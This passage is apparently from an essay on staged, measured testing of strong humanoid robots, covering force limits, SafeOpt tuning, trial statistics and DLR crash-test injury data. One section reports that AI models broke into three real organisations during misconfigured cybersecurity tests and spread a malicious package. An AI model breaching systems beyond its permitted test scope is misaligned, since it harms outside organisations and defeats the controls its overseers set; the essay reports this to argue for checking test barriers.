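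Robonaut 2's arm could hold about 20 pounds (9 kilograms), according to MIT Technology Review's *Safer robots will improve manufacturing* (2011). The original torso detected excessive force in two separate ways, with sensors in the shoulders and torque measurements at each joint, and could shut itself down without a connection to an outside computer. Robert Ambrose of NASA said in Route Fifty's *Robonaut 2 gets its space legs* (2014) that the moving robot paused after a light contact and shut off after a harder one.

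The next stage added a pair of climbing legs, which let the robot hit many more things. Electronic Design's *These robots are no danger will robinson* gives its weight with legs and battery as 600 pounds (272 kilograms). Astronauts move around by pushing off the station's surfaces, which can take kicks of up to 125 pounds, or about 560 newtons. The robot's own target was 100 pounds, or about 445 newtons, which is within what the surfaces can take but more than three times the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for lasting contact with a hand.

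Even slow movement can exceed that target. If the whole robot drifts at 0.2 metres per second and stops within a tenth of a second, it pushes with an average force of about 540 newtons. NASA therefore limited momentum (mass times speed) instead of speed alone, which let a light limb move quickly but kept the heavy body slow. Sensors in the legs could also shut the robot down if they measured too much force.

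NASA added protection along with the new capability. Its *ISS Mobility Upgrade* says the new system's protection against excessive force still works after two faults. The legs have no brakes, so an astronaut can stop the robot by bumping it and then push it out of a hatchway. The team repeated the full set of safety tests each time it changed the robot's code.

The team also raised autonomy in steps. At first, a second ground controller had to check each command against an approved list, and later software did this instead. A camera system let the robot detect whether it had flipped a switch and try again if it had missed.

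The project shows that a team can plan for a strong humanoid to work around people in stages over several years. It provides less evidence that the stages themselves prevented injuries, because the only robot worked among trained astronauts and had several other protections.

### Choosing the next setting with SafeOpt

A crew can also use statistics to decide how far to raise a limit. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) adapted an existing method, SafeOpt, and used it to tune a small four-rotor drone. The method adjusts a controller's settings and is meant to avoid any that would make the machine unstable.

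The engineers first supply one setting that they know is safe, even if it performs poorly, and a minimum acceptable performance. After each trial the program updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For every untried setting *a*, the model gives an estimate μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a). SafeOpt treats a setting as safe only if its pessimistic estimate reaches the minimum:

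μ(a) − βσ(a) ≥ J_min,

where J_min is the minimum performance and β determines how cautious the program is.

From the settings that pass, the program selects those that might outperform the best one so far and those whose results might show that more settings are safe. It tests the one with the most uncertain prediction, adds the result to the model and repeats the calculation. The safe region usually grows outwards from the first setting, because the model's predictions are most certain for settings close to those already tested.

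For a humanoid, the setting might be walking speed and the rule that the robot must stop within one metre. A longer stopping distance is worse, so the crew adds the uncertainty to the estimate instead of subtracting it. Suppose after some slow runs the model estimates a stopping distance of 55 centimetres at 0.8 metres per second, with an uncertainty of 8 centimetres. With β = 2, the pessimistic estimate is 55 + 2 × 8 = 71 centimetres, so the crew may try that speed. At 1 metre per second, the estimate is 80 centimetres and the uncertainty 15, which gives 110 centimetres, so the crew can't try that speed yet.

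If the robot then stops in 53 centimetres at 0.8 metres per second, the model's estimates for slightly higher speeds become less uncertain. The estimate for 1 metre per second might become 78 centimetres, with an uncertainty of 8. The pessimistic estimate would be 94 centimetres, and the crew could try that speed next.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a program to tune two settings of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which had to move one metre to the side within a five-second trial. Some of the 10,000 possible combinations would certainly have crashed it. In 30 trials the program found a smooth, fast response and never tried a combination that performed below the required minimum. An ordinary search program would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable, because the model's predictions were least certain there.

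But the usual version of the method is less safe than its theory suggests. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, point out that the mathematical guarantee holds only if β is carefully calculated. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations set β by a rule of thumb, usually β = 2, and so lost the guarantee. The drone experiment also used 2. In the paper's numerical experiments, such shortcuts sometimes led to significant errors in the safety bounds, even under fairly easy conditions.

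Even calculating β properly requires an upper limit on how complicated the relationship between settings and results can be, and engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose a version whose safety depends only on how fast the result can change as the settings change and how large the measurement error can be.

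Suppose the crew knows that the stopping distance can't grow by more than 20 centimetres for each extra 0.1 metres per second, and that its measurements are accurate to 5 centimetres. After measuring 53 centimetres at 0.8 metres per second, it can be sure the robot will stop within 98 centimetres at 1 metre per second. At 1.1 metres per second the distance could be as much as 118 centimetres, so the crew isn't allowed to try that speed yet. These limits are easier to understand and check, but a crew that has misjudged the robot's brakes may get them wrong too.

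SafeOpt also protects only against hazards the engineers choose to measure. A drone can, for example, follow its path perfectly and still hit someone. For work near people, the crew would have to set limits on stopping distance or contact force as well as performance, and stay outside the test area while the program searches.

### How many trials are enough

A substantial risk can remain even after a long run without failures. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the probability of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So after 300 trials without a failure, a crew still can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

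Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate p could still be after n trials without a failure. Setting the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives a p of about 3/n when p is small. The failure rate could still be about 10 per cent after 30 clean trials, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. If a robot hands objects to people 1,000 times a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean about ten failures a day.

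The rule assumes that the trials are independent and conditions stay the same. If the crew walks the robot 300 times across the same flat floor, the crew learns little about how the robot walks on carpet. If the crew changes the controller or raises the speed, it must start the count again. The rule doesn't directly apply to the 30 drone trials because they used different settings, but 30 trials are still too few to show that failures are rare.

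The number of trials should depend on how much harm a failure could do. In an empty room, a crew may accept 30 clean trials because the next fall might only crack a cover. Before people come close, the crew may want to show that fewer than one movement in 10,000 goes wrong. That would take 30,000 clean trials, or 500 hours at one trial a minute.

Two independent protections can reduce the number of trials needed. If 300 clean trials of each show that it fails at most 1 per cent of the time, both should fail together at most one time in 10,000. The crew then needs 600 trials instead of 30,000. But this calculation doesn't hold if both protections depend on the same wrong estimate.

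### Staged release of AI models

AI laboratories also release software in stages. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its Critical level of ability in cyberattacks. The company first offered the model to a limited set of organisations. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a wider release, in which the model refuses advanced cyber requests, and a plan to loosen some of these restrictions later. This resembles running strong motors under a software cap. However, a robot crew can calculate that its next step adds 25 per cent more energy, while a model's ability to break into computers has no comparable unit. A prototype robot is also in one room, while many people can use copies of a model at the same time.

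Anthropic, another AI laboratory, disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. A configuration mistake can leave a gap in a test's barriers, so robotics and AI crews should check those barriers before each stage. But a humanoid that gets past its barriers can hurt only people nearby, who can usually see it coming. A model with an internet connection can reach organisations anywhere, so a laboratory can't contain it by keeping people out of a room.

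### The objection that staging is slow and unrepresentative

Staged testing takes time. If each step needed two days for testing, analysis and a signature, the 11 torque steps and, say, another 20 for speed and load would take more than 60 working days. Every hardware change would send part of the robot back to an earlier stage. Robonaut 2 took almost six months to go from its first power-up to a handshake. A company racing a competitor may be tempted to skip steps.

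The crew can save much of this time without taking bigger steps. The drone's 30 trials needed only two and a half minutes of measured flight, because a program chose the next setting automatically. A crew can automate low-energy tests in an empty room in the same way and require signatures only for stages that expose people to a new danger.

The objection about data is harder to answer, because a robot under a low cap behaves differently from the finished product. Joint friction of 3 newton metres uses up a fifth of a 15-newton-metre cap but only 2 per cent of the joint's full 150. Engineers who tune the controller under the cap may have to tune it again at full strength.

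Defenders of staging can reply that the robot doesn't have to stay weak until the end. In the plan above, each joint reaches full strength on the bench in the second stage, and the whole robot moves at full speed in an empty room before anyone comes near it. The crew needs low limits mainly for the first run of each new part or controller and for the first tests with people. On this view, it matters most to increase people's exposure to the robot slowly, which still requires good fences.

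Some movements can't start small. To jump five centimetres, a robot has to leave the floor at about 1 metre per second, and legs that push with less than its weight won't lift it. A hoist can carry some of the weight in early attempts, but it also changes how the robot balances and lands. The first unsupported jump will therefore be a larger step than the method normally allows, and the crew should watch it from outside the room.

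## Can builders know how strong a prototype is?

Engineers need to calculate how hard a prototype can push, whether they limit its strength through hardware or software. They know the torque of its actuators, the lengths of its links and the weight of its parts, but a force calculated from these may be right for one pose, moment or controller and several times too low for another.

### The push of a nearly straight arm

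Suppose an arm has an upper arm and a forearm of equal length L, and an elbow actuator that produces a torque τ. The hand pushes directly away from the shoulder. If q is the angle by which the elbow bends away from straight, the elbow lies at a distance L·sin(q/2) from the line between shoulder and hand. The force acts along that line, and torque is force multiplied by distance, so

F = τ / (L·sin(q/2)).

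As the arm straightens, the elbow moves closer to the line and the same torque produces a larger force. The table gives the results for half-metre links and an elbow torque of 100 newton metres.

| Bend at the elbow | Distance left to full stretch | Push away from the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 29 cm | 283 N |
| 60° | 13 cm | 400 N |
| 30° | 3.4 cm | 773 N |
| 10° | 0.4 cm | 2,295 N |

A crew that divided the torque by the length of the forearm would expect 200 newtons, less than a tenth of the push at 10 degrees. A cap on the shoulder's torque wouldn't help either, because the line of force passes through the shoulder and the actuator there doesn't have to produce any torque.

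This also weakens the case for small motors. The 24-volt motor in the earlier example produces 6 newton metres through its gears, which gives 20 newtons at the end of a rigid 30-centimetre arm. If the same actuator drove an elbow halfway along the arm, the hand could push with about 460 newtons when the elbow was bent 10 degrees. In that pose, the actuator could produce no more than about 0.65 newton metres without exceeding the 50-newton limit for Class I robots.

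Because of this effect, even Haddadin and colleagues' light arm could break bones in a trapped face. They took 660 newtons as the force that breaks the upper jaw. If nothing detected the contact, a perfectly rigid arm could reach that force even after first touching the face 27 centimetres before full stretch. The hand moves slowly as the arm straightens, so a speed limit gives little protection.

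Collision detection with a threshold of 10 per cent of each joint's maximum torque greatly reduced the dangerous region, to about 2 centimetres. In a simulation of the real, slightly flexible arm with a threshold of 2 per cent, the robot reversed before the force reached 660 newtons. But detection is less sensitive in the positions where the arm is more dangerous. For the arm in the table, a threshold of 10 newton metres at the elbow corresponds to a push of 28 newtons at 90 degrees and 229 newtons at 10 degrees.

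A mechanical stop that keeps the elbow bent by at least 60 degrees would limit the push to 400 newtons and shorten the arm's reach by 13 centimetres. Haddadin and colleagues thought the arm could do most work just as well without stretching out fully. A humanoid's knees are harder to restrict this way, because standing on bent legs takes constant torque and heats the motors.

### Peak torque, springs and impacts

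A tester who calculates the force may also start with the wrong torque. Suppose the tester knows only the sustained torque of the KAIST arm's larger actuator, 56 newton metres, and calculates how hard an arm with half-metre links can push with its elbow at a right angle. The answer is about 160 newtons. At the peak torque of 180 newton metres, with the elbow bent 30 degrees from straight, the same arm could push with about 1,390 newtons. This is nearly nine times as much, because the errors in torque and elbow angle multiply.

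Even a measured peak can be lower than the robot's true maximum. Copper's resistance rises about 0.4 per cent per degree Celsius, so a motor whose current is limited only by its windings can draw about 30 per cent more at 20 °C than at 100 °C. A robot tested at the end of a long day, with warm motors and a half-empty battery, may be noticeably stronger the next morning.

In a joint with a spring, the arm can also move faster than its motor. Suppose a robot's hand snags on its tether, and over one second the motor winds up a spring by 10 centimetres, measured at the hand. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, it stores 5 joules, which the motor supplied at an average of 5 watts. When a technician frees the hand, the spring releases that energy in about a twentieth of a second, at an average of 100 watts. A hand with an effective mass of one kilogram would reach more than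 3 metres per second while the motor stood still. This wouldn't trigger a speed limit based on the motor's rotation, so a robot with springs also needs sensors on the links.

A controller can use the same effect deliberately, by timing the movement so that the spring releases its energy when the arm is already moving fast. For this reason, Haddadin and colleagues argued that a flexible joint can be more dangerous than a stiff one when the robot runs at its maximum speed. Engineers who add springs to make a robot gentler may unintentionally raise its top speed.

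The torque in a joint can also exceed its rating during an impact. When the German team drove their arm into a dummy's head at 1 metre per second or faster, the joint torques exceeded the specified maximum for several milliseconds. The arm's momentum twisted the joints, so a limit on motor current couldn't have prevented it. The torque peaked after the main blow to the head had passed, so the overload threatened the robot more than the person. But a crew that keeps testing with a damaged gear or torque sensor can no longer rely on its earlier measurements.

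### Effective mass in different poses

The estimate of effective mass in ISO/TS 15066 ignores the robot's pose. A more exact calculation uses the joint angles, how mass is distributed along the arm, and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues point out that in some poses the exact value is higher than the standard's estimate, so the standard's speed formula permits too much speed. If the estimate were 5 kilograms and the true value 10, the permitted speed for a trapped hand would be about 40 per cent too high, and the robot would deliver twice the permitted energy.

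Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force-measuring device 934 times. The force varied by more than 100 per cent depending on where the arm struck, and was highest at low points near the robot's base.

The team fitted an equation to the results. For the UR10e at 0.3 metres per second, it gives about 390 newtons at a point 70 centimetres out from the base and 14 centimetres above it, and about 210 newtons at a point 89 centimetres out and 46 centimetres up. The standard's formula gives about 320 newtons at both points. A crew that relied on the formula would exceed the expected force by about a fifth at the first point and run the robot too slowly at the second.

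The controller also affects the force in ways that outsiders can't calculate. The UR10e actively bounced back after each impact, while the KUKA arm kept pressing and oscillated. When the team lowered the KUKA's limit on external joint torque from 30 to 10 newton metres, the average impact force fell by only about 5 per cent.

For a prototype, the exact calculation is only as accurate as the engineers' model of the arm. Zanella and colleagues mention uncertain loads, friction and flexibility that the model leaves out. New cables, sensors and covers also add weight that engineers may not include in the model for weeks. The crew can check the result by letting a pendulum strike the arm in several poses, as AthenaZero's builders did at the wrist.

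### New controllers on the same hardware

A robot's previous top speed may reflect its software more than its motors. Boston Dynamics' Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, runs at up to 1.6 metres per second with its default controller. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller to run the same hardware at 5.2 metres per second. They trained the controller in simulation using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements and gradually favours those that earn a high score.

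At 3.25 times the speed, the robot has 10.6 times the kinetic energy. If it could stop within 20 centimetres at its old top speed, the same braking force would now take more than 2 metres to stop it. It also ran with all four feet off the ground for part of each stride, when it couldn't brake.

The team's first learned controller reached 3.7 metres per second. They then recorded the real robot's movements and adjusted eight values in the simulation until the two matched. The computer search started with a knee torque limit of 70 newton metres in each direction and ended with 97 in one direction and 109 in the other. These limits were chosen to give the best match, not measured directly from the motors. The team also made errors in the opposite direction, expecting more torque in the first runs than the robot produced.

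Miller and colleagues were trying to make Spot fast, so its speed surprised nobody. Their result still shows that people may not know what a machine can do even after it has been on the market for three years or more. A crew that took 1.6 metres per second as the hardware's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of three, and builders have much less experience with a prototype.

In other cases a learned controller did surprise its designers. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that fast walking and kicking often broke the gears in the robots' knees, because the feet hit the ground or the ball too hard. The controller also learned to make the robots lean forward, which sped up their walking, but the real robots often fell over. The designers had already limited each joint's range of motion. They then changed the scoring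 to penalise torque peaks above 5 newton metres in the knees and a lean of more than 11.5 degrees, and the gears rarely broke after that.

Such a penalty discourages high torque but doesn't set a maximum. *MoDem-V2* (2023) trained simulated robots on four tasks, including turning an object in the hand. The researchers tried penalties for high torque across a thousandfold range of strengths. The penalties could reduce torque later in training, but they didn't prevent a large spike when the robot began to learn from its own attempts. In the hardest task, the penalty stopped the robot from learning at all. A crew therefore can't use the forces a robot exerts after training to estimate the forces it will exert while it is still learning.

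### From slow tests to full speed

At a quarter of full speed, a robot has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy. Other quantities grow more slowly with speed or stay the same. The table compares a 50-kilogram robot at 0.5 and 2 metres per second. It assumes that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and that its arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms and strikes a free hand.

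| Quantity | At 0.5 m/s | At 2 m/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy of the robot | 6.25 J | 100 J | 16 times |
| Distance travelled before braking | 5 cm | 20 cm | 4 times |
| Distance travelled while braking | 2.5 cm | 40 cm | 16 times |
| Peak force on the free hand | 99 N | 396 N | 4 times |
| Lasting push from a 100 N·m joint at half a metre | 200 N | 200 N | none |

A crew can't predict the stopping distance at a higher speed by multiplying the distance at a lower speed by a single factor. The robot stops within 7.5 centimetres at the lower speed and within 60 centimetres at the higher one, an eightfold increase. If the crew multiplied the first measurement by four, it would get 30 centimetres and make the clear zone too small.

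Separating the reaction distance from the braking distance takes measurements at two speeds. The stopping distance at speed v is tv + cv², where t is the reaction time and c describes the braking. If a robot stops in 7.5 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second and in 20 centimetres at 1 metre per second, t is 0.1 seconds and c is 0.1 seconds squared per metre. The crew can then predict a stopping distance of 60 centimetres at the full speed of 2 metres per second. If the next test, at 1.5 metres per second, gives much more than the predicted 37.5 centimetres, something has changed, such as a foot slipping or a brake fading, and the prediction for full speed is no longer valid.

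Some problems don't appear in slow tests. The German dummy tests began at 0.2 and 0.7 metres per second, but Haddadin and colleagues reported overloaded joints only at 1 metre per second and above.

The same study simulated the arm hitting a trapped upper jaw. At 1 metre per second the force was about 600 newtons, just below the 660 that would break the bone, and at 2 metres per second it was about 1,200. A crew that recorded only whether the bone broke would not know how close the slower impact came to breaking it, so crews should record the forces as well as whether the robot passed.

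### What a crew can measure first

Stall force, the push a robot can exert against something that doesn't move, is the safest measurement to start with. The crew fixes the robot's base to a frame and has the hand press on a force sensor while everybody stays out of reach. The bench test described earlier measures the torque of one joint, but this test also accounts for the arm's geometry. In a two-link arm, the push at a bend of 30 degrees should be 2.7 times the push at 90 degrees with the same elbow torque. If it isn't, the crew's model of the arm is wrong. The test should start at low torque, because a nearly straight arm could break the sensor, and end with cool motors and a full battery. The crew should record the force in the first few seconds separately from the force the robot can sustain.

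The crew should measure speed and stopping distance next. For speed, it should use an outside camera, because the robot's own calculation may use a wrong gear ratio and may leave out movement from springs. The crew also needs to repeat the stopping tests with the heaviest load.

The crew can then measure contact force on a dummy. Haddadin and colleagues used a standard car-industry dummy with sensors in the head, neck and chest. They took 20,000 readings a second, which gave them at least 120 readings during a 6-millisecond peak. An ordinary sensor that takes 100 readings a second could miss the peak entirely. For tests with heavier robots, the team built a simple copy of the dummy's head because certified crash tests were expensive. A prototype laboratory could do the same if it checks the copy against a real dummy.

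Instruments can also reach their limit during the strongest impacts. The device Svarny and colleagues used could measure up to 500 newtons, and they discarded every reading above that. The torque sensors in the German arm reached a mechanical stop when the joints were overloaded. A crew that sees a reading at the top of the scale knows only that the true value is at least that high, and should fit a sensor with a higher limit before continuing.

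Builders can fit an equation that predicts impact force using a modest number of test impacts. Svarny and colleagues fitted their equation for the UR10e to 27 combinations of position and speed, and it underestimated the force in their other tests by at most 4 per cent. For the KUKA arm, the largest underestimate was about 9 per cent. They suggested adding 10 per cent to every prediction. But they tested only downward blows at 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second, and didn't expect the equations to work for other robots, directions or parts of the arm.

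All these measurements give a lower limit on the robot's strength, because they cover only one controller and the poses the crew tried. To choose straps, brakes and fences, the crew also needs an upper limit, which it can calculate from the highest current the motor drivers can physically pass, the worst-case pose, and the energy in any springs or raised loads. The upper limit will usually be well above anything the crew measures. Builders can therefore estimate a prototype's strength as a range, which is wide until they have tested the robot at full speed.

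### Telling the testers

Suppose two crews receive identical robots with the KAIST actuator. One crew knows that the actuator can produce 180 newton metres, but the other knows only that it can sustain 56. The second crew fits a brake that can hold 100 newton metres, believing that this is almost twice what it needs. Although the two robots are equally strong, the second crew's robot can overpower its brake without anyone in the room expecting it.

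Hidden strength also makes warnings harder to recognise. If a tester expects 56 newton metres and the sensor shows 120, they may reasonably suspect a faulty sensor, recalibrate it and continue. A tester who knew the peak figure would realise the reading could be correct, and would stop the test if the plan didn't call for that much torque.

Testers who don't know how strong a robot is also can't properly decide whether to accept the risk. A technician might agree to hold the tether of a robot that can barely lift a bag of shopping, but refuse if it could break an arm. The builders may have a good reason to fit stronger motors, but the technician still needs to know about them.

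Builders may want to keep a robot's full strength secret, either to hide it from competitors or to stop a curious tester from unlocking it. A confidentiality agreement deals with competitors, and a locked limit that needs a second person's approval helps with testers. Builders can use both without giving the crew a false figure.

Much concealment is probably accidental. An engineer may fit motor drivers that pass more current, or load a controller that moves the robot faster, without updating the specifications on the laboratory wall. Builders can also leave out their uncertainty. If they think a knee's peak torque is between 150 and 200 newton metres but tell the crew only "150", the crew will choose a brake that may be too weak. Knowing the full range would let the crew choose a brake for 200.

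## Does limiting force and power prevent injury?

Once a crew roughly knows a prototype's strength, it can choose limits on force, speed and power. To judge whether those limits will protect people, it also needs to know what impacts the human body can withstand without injury. Much of the evidence comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), whose researchers drove robots into crash-test dummies.

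### Crash tests with a car dummy

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) reported the first tests in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*. At the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, they drove DLR's 14-kilogram arm into the dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The arm had an effective mass of about 4 kilograms in the direction of the blow. It carried a blunt one-kilogram impactor, and the researchers did not test sharp edges.

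Sensors measured the acceleration of the dummy's head, the forces in its neck and the compression of its chest. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the crash safety of cars, sorts such readings into bands from very low to very high injury. All the readings fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band.

A volunteer then took the dummy's place. The arm struck the volunteer's chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to its top speed of 2.7 metres per second, and the head at up to 1.5 metres per second. The team had programmed the arm to keep moving after contact instead of reacting. The volunteer was unhurt. Haddadin and colleagues called this "the ultimate proof" of a very low risk, which is too strong for a test on one person. A child or a frail adult might have fared worse.

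The team also tested three industrial robots on its copy of the dummy's head. The robots weighed 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, and their effective masses were about 12, 67 and 1,870 kilograms. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, the calculated chance of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15 per cent, even for the largest robot. The calculation used the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from the car industry.

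### The Head Injury Criterion

The criterion combines how sharply a blow accelerates the head with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = T × A^2.5,

where T is a length of time in seconds and A is the head's average acceleration during that time, in multiples of g, the acceleration of a falling object. The analyst tries every interval within the blow, up to 36 milliseconds in the version DLR used, and keeps the highest result. An average of 50 g for 10 milliseconds gives 0.01 × 50^2.5, or about 177. Doubling the duration would double the score, but doubling the acceleration would multiply it by 5.7.

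*The “DLR Crash Report”*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, shows that a score of 650 on the Euro NCAP scale corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of serious injury, and a score of 1,000 to 20 per cent. The 2,350-kilogram robot scored 135 at 2.9 metres per second and 246 at 3.7. Under the US road-safety agency's conversion, those two blows carry a 1.2 and 3.6 per cent chance of serious injury. That conversion gives higher risks than Euro NCAP's, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

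A robot weighing more than two tonnes scored under 250, the figure 1X advertises for NEO, while moving at a jogging pace. A buyer can learn little from such a score about whether NEO could break a nose or crush a finger.

The first robotics researchers to use the criterion got scores about 300 times too high because of a mistake in the units. In 2004, Bicchi and Tonietti, and separately Zinn and colleagues at Stanford, entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of g. One g is 9.81 metres per second squared, so the mistake multiplied their scores by 9.81^2.5, or about 300. The blow in the example above would score 53,000 instead of 177. DLR simulated its light arm hitting a head at 2 metres per second and got a score of 28.8, which the same mistake would have turned into about 8,700.

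Scores like these make an ordinary arm moving at walking pace seem deadly, and special joints that soften the impact seem essential. DLR published a correction in 2007, and Bicchi and colleagues and Shin and colleagues each published another in 2008.

Even a correct score on the head injury criterion covers only one kind of harm. The car industry developed the criterion mainly to separate life-threatening head injuries from others, usually at speeds above about 10 metres per second. It can miss a cut or a broken cheekbone, and it doesn't register a slow squeeze, because a trapped head hardly accelerates. In *Head injury criterion*, a commentary on the proper use of the measure, Gao and Wampler (2009) stress that engineers have to consider many other factors before they call a robot safe.

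### Why speed matters more than mass in a free impact

In the collision model from earlier, the peak force of a free impact at speed v can never exceed v√(k·m_H), where k is the stiffness of the flesh and m_H the mass of the head. A robot with effective mass m_R produces the fraction

√(m_R / (m_R + m_H))

of that maximum. For a 4-kilogram head, DLR's light arm already reaches 71 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, m_R/(m_R + 4) has to equal 0.81, which makes m_R about 17 kilograms. Beyond that, extra mass adds almost nothing. Haddadin and colleagues compare a blow from an infinitely heavy robot at 2 metres per second to running into a wall at the same speed.

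The effect of speed has no such limit. Doubling the speed multiplies the HIC score by 5.7, because the head accelerates twice as hard for the same length of time. By this rule, the score should rise by a factor of 1.84 between the two fast tests with the largest robot, which were run at 2.9 and 3.7 metres per second. The measured scores differ by a factor of 1.82.

Reducing the effective mass helps if the design gets it well below 17 kilograms. The 54-kilogram robot had a flange at its tool that gave way under a hard blow, so the collision involved only the flange and the impactor, which together weighed 1.4 kilograms. The robot scored lower than DLR's light arm. By the formula, the flange reduced the peak force from 87 per cent of the maximum to 51 per cent.

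The chest has an effective mass of about 40 kilograms, so a robot would need an effective mass of about 170 kilograms to reach 90 per cent of the maximum force. The chest is also softer than the head, and a blow to it from the largest robot lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head. The robot kept pushing the ribs inwards while the heavy trunk was still accelerating.

In later tests at just over 4 metres per second, Haddadin and colleagues found that both the 235-kilogram and the 2,350-kilogram robot compressed the dummy's chest to the "very high" injury level, even though nothing was behind the dummy. At 2 metres per second, the largest robot had only just crossed from "very low" to "low". The result surprised the team, who had expected the head to be the most vulnerable part.

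Neck forces reached dangerous levels only above 4 metres per second, though this result is less certain because the dummy's neck is much stiffer than a person's. The team also tested head impacts with a barrier blocking the dummy's trunk. Raising the barrier from 8 to 16 centimetres almost doubled the force compressing the neck, from 670 to 1,296 newtons, and the robot hit the dummy a second time because it couldn't move away fast enough. A tester standing against a low bench might be in a similar position.

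### Broken bones at low HIC scores

The DLR blows scored low on the criterion, but their peak forces were in the thousands of newtons, which is enough to break bones in the face. The team therefore simulated impacts on individual bones. With a heavy robot, 0.5 to 1 metre per second was enough to break every bone it considered except the forehead, which could withstand about 2 metres per second. A robot with less than 5 kilograms of effective mass could move considerably faster, but at 2 metres per second even a light one could break the upper jaw.

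These thresholds are deliberately cautious. The simulation predicted that a forehead would break at 10 joules, but cadaver heads dropped on the ground usually did not break below 50. In other experiments, foreheads broke at 37 joules, or at forces of 2,000 to 3,000 newtons when the contact area was small. The team estimated that its limits were too strict by about a factor of two. But the figures vary widely between cadavers, and the team warned against applying them to children or elderly people.

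### Why detection and softer joints came too late

Collision detection didn't change the injury scores for a hard blow to the head. To test whether detection was too slow, the team put an accelerometer on the impactor and switched the arm to a yielding mode within a millisecond, but the scores stayed the same.

The motors are too weak to remove the energy in time. Stopping 4 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second within 5 milliseconds takes an average force of 1,600 newtons. Applying that force 80 centimetres from the shoulder requires 1,280 newton metres of torque, about seven times the peak torque of the KAIST arm's larger actuator.

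Softer joints didn't help either, because DLR's arm was already flexible enough to keep the mass of the motors' rotors from adding to the impact. The joint torque began to rise only when the blow to the head was nearly over. In a simulation of the same blow with softer joints, the HIC score stayed at 28.8. The impact came from the mass of the links, which softer joints don't reduce.

Padding reduces the peak force of a blow, because that force depends on the stiffness of whatever lies between the two masses. If the arm strikes a free upper jaw with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre at 2 metres per second, the peak force is about 890 newtons, above the 660 newtons that break the bone. A pad a third as stiff as the jaw would cut the combined stiffness to a quarter and the force to about 450 newtons. The pad would compress by 1.3 centimetres, so it has to be thicker than that or it will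 compress fully and stop cushioning the blow.

### Trapped heads and chests

In *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) presumed that clamping explains many of the deaths around industrial robots. The simulations in the table support this. In them, the robot hits a trapped head at 2 metres per second and brakes as hard as it can once it detects the collision. The last two columns come from the collision model, with no braking and a jaw that breaks at 660 newtons.

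| Robot | Force on trapped upper jaw at 2 m/s | Force on trapped forehead at 2 m/s | Speed that breaks a free jaw | Speed that breaks a trapped jaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1,200 N | 3,500 N | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 54 kg | 2,200 N | 6,900 N | 1.2 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 235 kg | 5,100 N | 16,300 N | 1.1 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 2,350 kg | 23,600 N | 86,300 N | 1.0 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

At 2 metres per second, all four robots would break the jaw, and all except the lightest would break the forehead. The light arm's 3,500 newtons could also break the forehead if the contact area were small. The safe speed hardly depends on the robot when the head is free to move, but when the head is trapped, it falls from a slow walking pace for the lightest robot to five centimetres per second for the heaviest. Braking would raise that last figure somewhat, but a crew that tested a heavy robot only on a free-standing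 dummy would still badly overestimate the safe speed for a trapped head.

The simulation also stops being valid once a bone breaks. The face then offers much less resistance, and the robot can push further in and cause a worse injury. In DLR's results for a trapped chest, heavier robots also caused greater compression.

After the first impact, how hard the robot presses depends on its motors. The DLR team had its light arm press on a trapped dummy's chest while straightening, which is the pose in which an arm can push hardest. The chest compressed by up to 12 millimetres, more than twice as far as in the team's earlier free impacts with this arm, but still within the tolerance for cars. Collision detection worked here because the force built up over a large fraction of a second. It registered every contact and reduced the force considerably.

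### What torque limiters can and cannot do

A torque limiter is a clutch that slips, or a fuse that cuts the motor's current, when the load gets too high. In *Safety Properties and Collision Behavior of Robotic Arms with Elastic Tendon Actuation*, Lens, von Stryk and Karguth (2012) simulated the effect of adding a torque limiter to the BioRob, a very light arm whose motors pull on the joints through elastic tendons. They assumed a serious fault in which every motor receives its full 12 volts and the arm strikes a surface as stiff as a human neck at 6.3 metres per second, then keeps pressing. They also simulated the same arm with other kinds of drive.

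| Drive | Peak force | Lasting force |
|---|---|---|
| Motors near the base, elastic tendons | 179 N | 79 N |
| Motors near the base, rigid tendons | 334 N | 80 N |
| Motors in the joints, with springs | 700 N | 90 N |
| Motors in the joints, rigid | 822 N | 90 N |

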